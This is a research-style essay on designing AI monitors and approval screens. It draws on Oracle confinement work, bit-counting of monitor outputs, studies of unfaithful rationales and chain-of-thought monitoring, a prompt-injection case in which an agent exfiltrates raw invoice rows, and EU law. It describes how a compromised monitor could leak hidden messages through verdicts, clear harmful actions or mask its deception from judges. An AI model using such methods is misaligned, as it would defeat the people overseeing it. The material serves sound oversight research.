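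The idea comes from work on Oracles, which are hypothetical AI systems confined to answering questions. Confinement alone doesn't make an Oracle safe, because its answers can still influence the people who read them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that the Oracle would need much longer to manipulate anyone. It also warned that every extra question or possible answer would give the Oracle more room to pass on a secret message.

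### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this suggestion into a formal design. They assume a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, acts to maximise its reward, and would get the most reward by escaping confinement. They also assume that at least one of its possible outputs, $e$, would eventually lead to its escape. An Oracle that can choose any output will therefore produce $e$, whatever the question.

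A low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list $L$, and the designers make sure that $e$ is not on it. If they know that every answer on the list is safe, they don't have to understand the Oracle's aims or recognise its lies. Safety is easiest to establish for a short list. The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

The reward gives the Oracle a reason to pick the most useful of the safe answers. If $L$ is a list of companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week, the reward for answer $o$ could be

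$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

where $r(o)$ is that company's rank at the end of the week. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the Oracle aims only at the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

The argument applies only partly to monitors. Restricting a monitor to "flag" or "clear" prevents it from asking the engineer to switch off logging or give it more access. But the designers of an Oracle leave every dangerous answer off the list, while a monitor's list has to include "clear", which is dangerous whenever the action under review is harmful. A commenter in *Contest*, a forum thread in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle, saw the same problem with Oracles that recommend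 a course of action. The commenter argued that if one option would stop a hostile AI that was going to reward the Oracle, the Oracle would recommend a different option.

### Counting the bits

A choice among $N$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information.

| The monitor's report | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Flag or clear | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight reason codes | 8 | 3 bits |
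| A score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| One of 2,000 line numbers with one of eight codes | 16,000 | 14 bits |
| 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10,000²⁰⁰ | about 2,700 bits |

The last figure is an upper limit, since most strings of words make no sense. But even at one bit per word, the paragraph would carry 200 bits. A verdict also usually carries less than its maximum, because one answer is much more common than the other. The monitor in the worked example flags 585 of 10,000 actions, so its verdict carries about 0.32 bits per action.

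The bits add up over many cases. Ten thousand verdicts could carry 10,000 bits, enough for 1,250 characters of plain text, or roughly 200 words. A monitor that flagged its usual share of cases could still send about 3,200 bits. An engineer who reads one verdict at a time is unlikely to find a message, but another AI system with access to the whole log could.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar problem with two Oracles. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be safe, but the two together might form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if someone can verify the first half and settle the first Oracle's reward before the second Oracle starts.

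Even that may not be enough, because Oracles that reason alike could cooperate without communicating, as Armstrong conceded in a later forum post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Each would supply a fragment of a design for a hostile AI, expecting the others to do the same, and the finished AI would reward them all. He added that this depends on the Oracles' decision-making and incentives, and on the precautions people take. One commenter suggested that each Oracle should answer as if its own algorithm always produced nothing, so that the others would have nothing to cooperate with. Another objected that whoever asks the question would then have to model the other Oracles. Copies of an ordinary monitor could do harm together much more simply, because copies with the same unwanted aim would clear the same kinds of action without coordinating.

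Reliance can build up over many cases too. In a mathematical model, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, lets $\varepsilon_t$ be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice in round $t$, with

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the current message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. For example, if the person starts with no reliance, $\eta$ is always 0.05 and reliance never fades, they follow more than half of the advice after 14 messages. In Oberman's example, an advisor that maximises approval never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16, so a test with short sessions would miss the behaviour. Checking each message for undue influence might also miss it, because a message can build reliance while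 recommending what the person would have done anyway.

Oberman shows that relying more on an advisor never increases, and can reduce, what people can secure by their own choices, provided that the advisor can recommend every action open to them. That condition seems to hold when a judge can only approve or refuse, even if the monitor's report is a single bit. The model is deliberately simplified and leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, such as an engineer who sees a flag and decides to look up the password.

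### Reason codes and the loss of usefulness

A short list also limits what the monitor can contribute. Armstrong acknowledged in the contest thread that people could no longer ask an Oracle any question they liked or clarify terms in a long discussion. Some of the entries worked around this limit by designing the list well. In "Bug Finder", each answer combined a location in a program with a type of bug, such as "buffer overflow" or "other". Experts would search that location for that type of bug, and the Oracle's reward would depend on how serious a bug they found.

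A monitor could report on a log in the same way. "Line 212, live credential" takes 14 bits and points the engineer to the password. If a program copies the line from the log, the monitor can't misquote it or add a reassuring interpretation. It could still choose the wrong reason code or a misleading line. The category in Claude Code's notice, such as "Data Exfiltration", already works much like a reason code.

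The codes cover only the reasons their designers foresaw. An action might be harmful for some other reason, and the engineer would learn little from a code that meant "other". The designers could add more codes over time, but each one would let the monitor send more information and give engineers another category to learn.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a similar restriction between AI agents. An agent that reads untrusted text can pass only whole numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second agent with greater powers, so an instruction that an attacker has planted in the text can't reach the second agent as text. This limits the kind of message more than the amount of information, since a long enough number could encode a whole book. If a monitor can answer only with reason codes, a line planted in the engineer's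 log could still cause it to answer "clear", but it couldn't pass the attacker's sentence on to the engineer.

### Scoring rationales that no judge reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, allows long answers but removes the reward for manipulating people with them. Occasionally and at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the true outcome and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the operators shut the Oracle down with zero reward before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

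$$R' = I_E\,R,$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and $R$ measures accuracy. If people read a manipulative answer, the Oracle gets no reward for it, and when it can earn a reward, nobody reads the answer. For a question about a number $F$, the designers could use $R = -(F-o)^2$, which the Oracle maximises on average by answering with its honest expectation of $F$.

That expectation is for the case where nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when the forecasts stayed hidden, but not when investors and customers read them and changed their behaviour. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the public read a forecast of 6.

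Armstrong and O'Rourke don't propose it, but developers could use a similar design to train monitors. They could reward a monitor's rationale only when no judge reads it, so that the monitor would get no reward for persuading judges. They might select 1% of cases at random after the monitor has written its report and withhold those reports from the judge. A reviewer would examine each selected case without the report, and a program would compare the reviewer's findings with the monitor's. Judges would read the other reports, but their reactions wouldn't affect the monitor's training. A question about a password suits this method because reading the report doesn't change whether the password is live.

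A program can easily compare verdicts, line numbers and reason codes, but grading an argument is much harder. If a person or a language model does the grading, the monitor again has a reader to persuade. The method also doesn't protect against text that an attacker plants later, or against software that rewrites the report before it reaches the judge.

Selecting the cases after the monitor has answered matters because a monitor that recognises tests could behave well only during them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends random checks of this kind, for example of a thousand answers. If all thousand were correct, the developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%. But a monitor that lied once in 10,000 cases would have about a 90% chance of passing.

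Commenters in the forum thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* raised practical objections. The automated grader has to withstand manipulation by a very capable AI, which may be as hard as the original problem. Learning is also slow when few cases are scored. At 1%, only about 6 of the 585 flagged cases would count towards the monitor's training. One reply was to train the system thoroughly first and use the random cases only to keep it up to date.

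A commenter on Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper* asked why a counterfactual Oracle wouldn't give the same manipulative answer every time it was questioned, since people would eventually read it and release the Oracle. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic and the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so the Oracle gains nothing from a later release. When a commenter objected that this assumes the AI will "play nice", he answered that designers choose the reward and can, in theory, make it episodic.

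Training may not produce the aim the designers chose. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, another forum post, lists this as an open problem with the design. Some commenters on the post argued that common training methods favour systems with aims limited to the current episode. Others thought that systems with longer-term aims could emerge anyway, perhaps because such aims are simpler or more natural. If the second group is right, a monitor could score well in every hidden case and still use the other cases to gain influence over the judge.

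### What a compromised monitor can cost

In the earlier example, an honest monitor's rationales reduced the total loss from 595 to 245. Suppose the monitor is instead compromised and writes weak rationales for the 80 harmful actions that had strong ones. The judge still blocks only the actions with strong rationales, so it releases these 80.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Judge's decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
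| Strong rationale | 0 | 45 | Block | 45 |
| Weak rationale | 90 | 450 | Allow | 900 |
| No flag | 10 | 9,405 | Allow | 100 |
| Total | 90 + 10 | 9,900 | | 1,045 |

With flags alone, the judge would have blocked all 585 actions, and the cost would have stayed at 595. Which design is better therefore depends on how likely the monitor is to be compromised. Let $q$ be that probability and $H$ the cost of a missed harmful action. The two designs have the same expected cost when

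$$45 + 20H + 80Hq = 495 + 10H,$$

which gives a break-even probability of

$$q^* = \frac{450 - 10H}{80H}.$$

If $H$ is 10, rationales lower the expected loss as long as the probability of compromise is below about 44%. If $H$ is 40, that limit drops to 1.6%, because the weak group's 10 harmful actions cancel most of the benefit of an honest monitor, while a deceptive one does four times as much damage as when $H$ is 10. The formula holds for $H$ between 5.5 and 45. Below 5.5, a judge with bare flags would do better to allow everything, and above 45, the judge would block the weak group even if the monitor were honest.

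The calculation assumes that the judge relies on the monitor's honest record and doesn't open the logs or notice any change. An attentive judge might notice that the number of strong rationales had fallen from 125 to 45. But the monitor could hide the drop by writing strong rationales for 80 harmless actions, which would raise the cost further, to 1,125.

A judge who knew $q$ would never do worse on average with rationales than without them, because this judge would stop releasing the weak group whenever $q$ was above the break-even probability. Rationales become dangerous when the judge trusts the monitor too much, and nobody can determine the right value of $q$ from the monitor's past record.

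The length of the rationale doesn't affect this calculation. A monitor that could add only the word "strong" or "weak" to each flag would save just as much when honest and do just as much damage when compromised. Aybas and Turkel (2019) explain in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* that, in economists' standard model of persuasion, a sender gains nothing from having more messages than the receiver has actions to choose from. Two messages are therefore enough to steer a judge who can only approve or refuse. The model assumes that the sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing messages and that the receiver updates beliefs perfectly.

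Real judges don't update perfectly, and arguments can sway them more than bare answers do. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students changed their minds 42% of the time after a discussion and 17% of the time after a bare answer. If engineers who had correctly decided to refuse the 80 harmful actions changed their minds as often, about 34 of the actions would get through after a discussion and 14 after a bare "clear", for a loss of 336 or 136. The students had no logs to consult, so these numbers only illustrate how a short answer could help by making a false verdict less persuasive. The monitor can still give a false verdict.

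### Harm by silence

So far, the compromised monitor has still flagged the 80 harmful actions. If it also decides which actions reach the judge, it can clear the harmful ones, which then run immediately without the judge seeing them.

| Total cost | Flags alone | Flags with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Honest monitor | 595 | 245 |
| Compromised monitor flags the 80 actions with weak rationales | 595 | 1,045 |
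| Compromised monitor clears the 80 actions | 1,395 | 1,045 |

When the monitor does not flag these actions, hiding its rationales protects nobody. With flags alone, 90 harmful actions get through, for a loss of 900, and the judge blocks 495 harmless ones. Rationales would still help the judge release most of those harmless actions, so withholding the rationales adds 350 to the loss. For the same range of $H$, rationales are now the better choice however likely the monitor is to be compromised, so the break-even probability no longer applies.

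Withholding rationales can therefore protect the judge only if the monitor can't keep harmful actions from reaching the judge. The designer could send every high-stakes action, such as an upload to a public site, to the judge regardless of the monitor's verdict. Alternatively, the flags could come from a fixed rule or a second model that doesn't share the monitor's weakness. However, a fixed rule would miss an agent that found another way to publish the file.

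Sending more cases to the judge takes time. Suppose a rule selects 300 actions for careful reading, including 60 of the 80 harmful actions that the compromised monitor would clear, and the reading always reveals the harm. If the time to read each case counts as 0.5 units of harm, reading all 300 counts as 150. If the monitor is compromised, this prevents 600 units of harm, or 10 per harmful action. If it is honest, the judge would have blocked those 60 anyway. Counting only these actions, the rule is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 25%, or above about 6% if each missed harmful action does 40 units of harm.

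For actions outside the rule, the employer could have someone read a random sample of those the monitor cleared. With an honest monitor, 10 of the 9,415 cleared actions are harmful, and a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. If the monitor has also cleared the other 80 harmful actions, the chance rises to about 61%. Reading the sample would cost 50, but the reader would usually discover the problem only after the harmful actions had run.

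## Keeping reasons for audit when the judge does not see them

An auditor who reviews a sample of past cases can read the monitor's reasons even if the judge never saw them. A judge would use those reasons to decide whether this upload should go ahead. The auditor would use them to find out why some decisions went wrong and to repair the monitor or the procedure around it, with no agent waiting for an answer. Gaube and colleagues make a similar division in their framework for oversight. Real-time overseers stop or correct single outputs, while systemic overseers look across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts. People in these roles don't all need the same information.

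### A sealed log, step by step

A designer could therefore give the judge a verdict and keep the reasons for the auditor. None of the experiments described so far tested this arrangement as a whole, but it would work roughly like this:

1. The monitor reads the upload request, the log and the conversation, writes down its reasons, and only then gives a verdict.
2. A separate program stores the reasons together with the verdict, the exact material the monitor read and the version of the model. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the stored text, and saves it where neither the monitor nor the agent can write.
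3. The engineer sees the request and the flag, and approves or refuses. The program records this decision before it releases the reasons to anyone.
4. An auditor draws cases at random, including ones where the monitor and the engineer both seem to have been right. Reading only the known failures would miss faults that haven't caused one yet.
5. For each case, the auditor first finds out whether the action was harmful, for instance by looking up the password. Only then does the auditor open the reasons and compare them with the verdict, the engineer's decision and the outcome.

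The hash shows that nobody has changed the reasons since the monitor wrote them, but not that they were true.

A program could do some of the comparing. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a language model labels each rationale as consistent with its verdict, contradictory or unclear, without assessing whether the verdict is right. This check would catch a monitor that argues for allowing an upload and then flags it, but most errors don't involve such a contradiction. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of AI evaluators, people read rationales for verdicts that disagreed with human reviewers. They could infer the evaluator's wrong verdict from 87% of these rationales and the correct one from 2%, so a consistency check would have passed most of them.

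*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is stricter and counts a rationale as correct only if it names the specific error the researchers planted. A general remark that one answer is better doesn't count, and neither does pointing to some other error. An employer could plant live passwords in test logs and score the monitor's sealed reasons the same way.

### A right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose the agent tries to upload a build log to a site the company has never used, and this time the password in the log is live. The monitor flags the upload. The engineer opens the log, finds the password and refuses the upload. The sealed rationale reads, "This team has never sent files to this address, so the upload should not go ahead," with no mention of the password.

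An auditor who had only verdicts and outcomes would count this as a correct flag. An auditor who also has the rationale can suspect that the monitor missed the password, and rerun the monitor on the same log with the address changed to that of a site the team uses every day. If the monitor now clears the upload, the auditor has found a fault before it caused damage.

In the earlier example, the monitor correctly flagged 90 of 100 harmful actions. If 30 of those flags rested only on unfamiliar addresses, the hit rate would drop from 90% to 60% once the agent switched to familiar ones, and the 30 extra misses would add 300 to the loss. An auditor who read the reasons for 10 of the 90 correct flags, chosen at random, would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the 30. If the fault affected only 5 of the 90 flags, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 45%.

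*Judging the Justification* (2026) contains a real case of this kind, in which an AI evaluator compared two answers to a question. It correctly preferred answer A in two of its evaluations. In one, it noticed a conversion error in answer B. In the other, it said that B's result of "about 5 minutes" was correct and preferred A largely for its presentation.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares AI evaluators' reasons with the key reasons people identified, and even the most advanced models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. Some models with similar accuracy differed clearly in consistency. But a choice can have several good reasons, so a model's reasons can differ from the human ones without being bad.

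### Whether the log records the real reasons

The auditor could find the fault because the rationale was faithful. An unfaithful rationale might have cited the password instead. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for systematically producing explanations that persuade people but cite features that didn't cause the decision.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, looked for such explanations in six language models. Each model chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers added irrelevant labels to the texts, such as dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts for each kind of label.

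On the factual answers, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points and Llama 3's by 37, but the dates never appeared in either model's reasons. They appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's reasons and 57% of Qwen3's, but these models' choices shifted by similar amounts. On the creative texts, the dates hardly ever appeared in Gemma 3's and Qwen3's reasons, but swapping them still shifted both models' choices by about 30 points. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on these texts shifted by 71 points, and the dates never appeared in its reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported the same pattern. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that an audit based on rationales would greatly underestimate some of these biases.

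These are older models, and the required format put the choice before the reason, so the reason can't have contributed to the choice. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested seven newer models that reason at length before answering. The tasks were everyday choices, numerical ratings, multiple-choice questions and coding. The researchers added an irrelevant detail that changed the model's answer, such as a remark that critics had attacked one airline's labour practices. In one version, the prompt only included the detail. In the other, it also told the model to act on the detail and conceal having done so.

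A reader based on GPT-5 then acted as the auditor. It was given the reasoning and told which detail to look for. When the models were instructed to conceal the detail's influence, the reader detected 60% to 94% of the changed answers, because the instructions tended to appear in the reasoning. Without such instructions, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four tasks and by 11 points in a third. An auditor may therefore detect a planted command that the monitor obeyed more easily than a bias that nobody told it to hide.

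Attempts to reduce a bias can make it harder to find. When Duzan and Stickland added instructions like those developers use against irrelevant influences, detection in the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, but the irrelevant details still influenced the answers. Telling a monitor to ignore web addresses might similarly remove them from its reasons without removing their effect on its verdicts.

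Detection improved when the model could not be influenced without reasoning. The researchers replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts: another company ran the airline, a contractor handled its baggage, and the contractor had withheld overtime pay. Detection in the everyday choices then rose from 12% to 51%.

These rates make a large difference to the audit. If the monitor's reasons mentioned the influence of the address in only 12% of the 30 flags, or about 4 of them, an auditor who read the reasons for 10 of the 90 correct flags would have about a 38% chance of seeing such a mention. At 51%, or about 15 flags, the chance would be about 86%. A real auditor might do worse, since GPT-5 had been told what to look for.

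The log can still be useful when it is incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model explained its answer and a second used the explanation to predict how the first would answer a related question. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested and seemed to contain some information that an outside observer couldn't have supplied.

The auditor can treat the stored reasons as leads. If a rationale mentions the address, the auditor can change the address and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor may want to run the same test even when no rationale mentions the address, because it could still have affected the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a similar test, which checks whether a detail that shouldn't matter changes the decision or the explanation. These tests require the exact material that the monitor read, so storing that material may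 be even more important than storing the reasons.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also test whether a stated step plays any part in the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a model that looked for security holes in code. Suppressing the pattern of activity associated with identifying a hole changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random patterns changed 5 to 11. The difference suggests that the stated step had some influence, but this test falls far short of checking a whole rationale.

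### What the split costs

Sealing the reasons prevents the judge from correcting errors they would have spotted immediately. Anthropic's classifier, for example, tended to misjudge whether the user had consented, which the user would know. An engineer who read "The user asked for this log to be public" could reject the claim immediately, whereas an auditor reading it a week later would have to work out what the engineer had meant, and the file would already be public.

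Auditing can't justify withholding the reasons from the judge, because an auditor could read them whether or not the judge did. Withholding them is worthwhile only if they would mislead the judge more than they would help.

Appeals also take longer. If the team that wanted the upload contests the refusal, the engineer can explain only what they saw themselves, and the team can't respond to the monitor's reasons until someone releases them. The program could release the reasons automatically once it has recorded the engineer's decision. But if the engineer can still revise that decision, the reasons may sway them then.

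Auditors can be persuaded by bad arguments too. In the same study of security holes, Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models assess other models' analyses of program code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had found 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the jury labeled only 4 of them incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a claim that null characters embedded in a text would make the program write beyond the memory set aside for it. The human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null character. When the researchers made the jury demand quoted evidence, it accepted almost no analysis as correct.

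Two human reviewers with the same material agreed moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15 with either reviewer. A human auditor therefore seems safer for this work, though the reviewers' disagreements suggest that one may not be enough. The auditor should also be harder to persuade if they establish the facts before opening the rationale, as in step 5.

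If developers reward the monitor for reasons that auditors approve of, it may learn to write to please them, much as an Oracle without the counterfactual design might learn to manipulate its readers. Duzan and Stickland cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to obscure that reasoning. Developers can avoid rewarding this by using audit findings to choose new test cases and correct verdicts, while leaving the wording of the reasons out of the reward.

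### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Some philosophers argue that no one needs an AI system's reasons if the system is accurate enough. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case before answering it. Alex London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and argues that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable can harm patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that people are justified in believing the results of a reliable process. Their standard of reliability requires more than high test scores. A program that inferred criminality from faces would fail it because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that the pattern of outcomes is enough to reveal discrimination.

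The fault in the example gives this side some support. Tests that varied the web address would have exposed the fault without any rationale, if someone had thought to run them.

Buijsman replies that even someone who cares only about outcomes should want explanations, because people decide what to do with the AI's output. In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could revise their answers after seeing the answers of an AI that was 86% accurate. They scored 53.9% with its help, while a group without it scored 55.5%. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another study, of 181 recruiters assessing job candidates, those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

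Both studies show that an accurate AI can fail to improve decisions, but neither shows that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that most experiments find little benefit from explanations, and suggests that the ones tested didn't make the AI easier to understand. A study by Nicolas Spatola, in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot, supports him more directly. People who received only answers relied on the chatbot more than those who also received explanations, and still did after its accuracy dropped.

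Buijsman also argues that explanations are useful after a mistake. People can't contest the reasoning behind a decision if they don't know what it was, and developers can repair a system more precisely if they know why it failed. This supports keeping a log of the reasons whether or not the judge reads it. However, Buijsman bases this part of his argument more on reasoning than on experiments, and he admits that developers often can do little to fix a model except retrain it. An unfaithful log would also weaken the argument, since it could lead developers to look for the wrong fault.

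Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one that people can explain. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the monitor alone or the whole process has to be accurate. Testing the monitor alone doesn't show whether the monitor, the engineer, the appeals and the later repairs together produce good decisions.

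His other arguments concern people's ability to shape their own lives and challenge those with power over them, which matters even if explanations don't change the results. He concludes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if they can't explain the AI. He gives the example of a health insurer whose AI system pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help. An employee who rejects a claim can give their own reasons.

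By this standard, a flag without an explanation is a poor design if the engineer refuses the upload just because of it, since the engineer then has no other reason to give. A monitor that worked like the insurer's system would let safe uploads through and send the rest to the engineer as cases that need attention. The engineer might still guess that the monitor had classified the upload as suspicious, but would have to find a reason before refusing it.

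### What European law requires, and for whom

European Union law also treats the overseer and the person affected by a decision separately. The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it. Neither article requires a written argument for each output.

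These rules probably do not cover an ordinary coding agent or its monitor. They might cover the monitor of an agent running a water supply, as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, ties that term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

The amendment also postponed Articles 13 and 14. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the start date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's opening recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI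 Act Documents*, systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision affecting them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, and it is unclear how useful the right is before then.

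Data protection law already requires explanations of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises case C-203/22, in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", including which of her data the company had used and how. It suggested that the company might tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

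Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that neither an algorithm nor a detailed step-by-step description is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. To protect trade secrets, a company must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A company therefore can't refuse to give an explanation just because it has sealed the log.

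If a monitor flags an application for a phone contract and an employee refuses it, the stored rationale could help the company answer the applicant. But the words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter too, because a fluent rationale that left out the decisive factor would not describe what the system did. Rerunning the monitor with different data could give a better answer, and is close to what the court suggested. The company might argue that the decision wasn't automated because an employee made it, but that would be weak if the employee simply followed the flag.

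A verdict-only display could probably comply with Article 14 if the judge can open the underlying material, knows how often the monitor errs, and has the time and authority to overrule it. If the judge has only the flag, it is hard to see how they could interpret it or know when to override it. The applicant's right doesn't depend on what appeared on the judge's screen. The company can satisfy that right from its records if it has kept enough to reconstruct how the monitor reached its verdict.

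## What to show a person who must approve an AI agent's action

An engineer who must approve a request while the agent waits has seconds to decide, whereas an auditor can spend an afternoon on one stored case. The request may also give no sign of the harm. An agent can take dozens of steps before it asks for approval, and steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user has forbidden.

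Approval prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents working with files and found 31 in which the prompt told the user too little. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. In 80 reports, actions ran without anyone reviewing them, in some cases because users had switched the prompts off rather than answer hundreds per session.

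### A permitted step in a forbidden job

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that no single step reveals. A user has an agent check a company's supplier invoices and tells it to give the outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaches the user's instruction only because of what the agent copied into the file earlier.

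To make that connection visible, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. They compared it with three simpler displays:

| Display | What the reviewer reads about the invoice request |
|---|---|
| Short prompt | A brief description of the action |
| Exact arguments | Also the tool, the file and the recipient |
| Full log | Also the user's original restriction and every recorded step, in time order |
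| Ledger | The same facts as the full log, with the relevant steps linked to the request and their combined effect in one statement |

In the invoice case, the ledger's statement begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and then notes that sending the file would pass it to the approved auditor. A rationale would also include the argument that the reviewer should refuse because the user allowed only totals, and raw rows are not totals. The ledger shows the user's own words on the same screen without calling the request a violation, so the reviewer decides whether to refuse.

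The statement is closer to evidence than to a rationale, because the reviewer can check it by opening the two recorded steps it is based on. But the monitor writes the statement itself instead of quoting the recorded steps, so it could link the wrong steps or leave one out. The statement leaves less room for misleading interpretation than the explanation in the scam-message experiment, which cited real words from the message but interpreted them as harmless.

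The statement is only as good as the record behind it. A separate program records the calls the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own description of them. When the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading the sources $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor applies the rule

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the set of everything from which $z$ descends. A file therefore can't lose its connection to a sensitive source when the agent renames or reformats it. The rule is deliberately cautious, and this has a drawback. A file of totals also descends from the raw rows, because the agent has to add them up. The reviewer may need to open the linked steps to see whether the agent summed the rows or copied them.

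### Eighty reviewers and four displays

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. No display showed a verdict. Each group saw the same type of display for harmless and harmful requests, so volunteers could not use the type of display to tell which requests were harmful. The last two rows of the table give the sensitivity and criterion calculated from the approval rates.

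| | Short prompt | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion ($c$) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

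Reviewers with more information distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, and they also refused more readily. They approved 24% of the harmful requests and refused 14% of the harmless ones. If the ledger had only made them refuse more readily, those figures would have been about 33% and 21%.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. Harmful approvals fell from 66 with the short prompt to 39 with the full log and 29 with the ledger. After adjustment for task type and length, the difference between the log and the ledger was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little firmer, since the interval for the median saving ran from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

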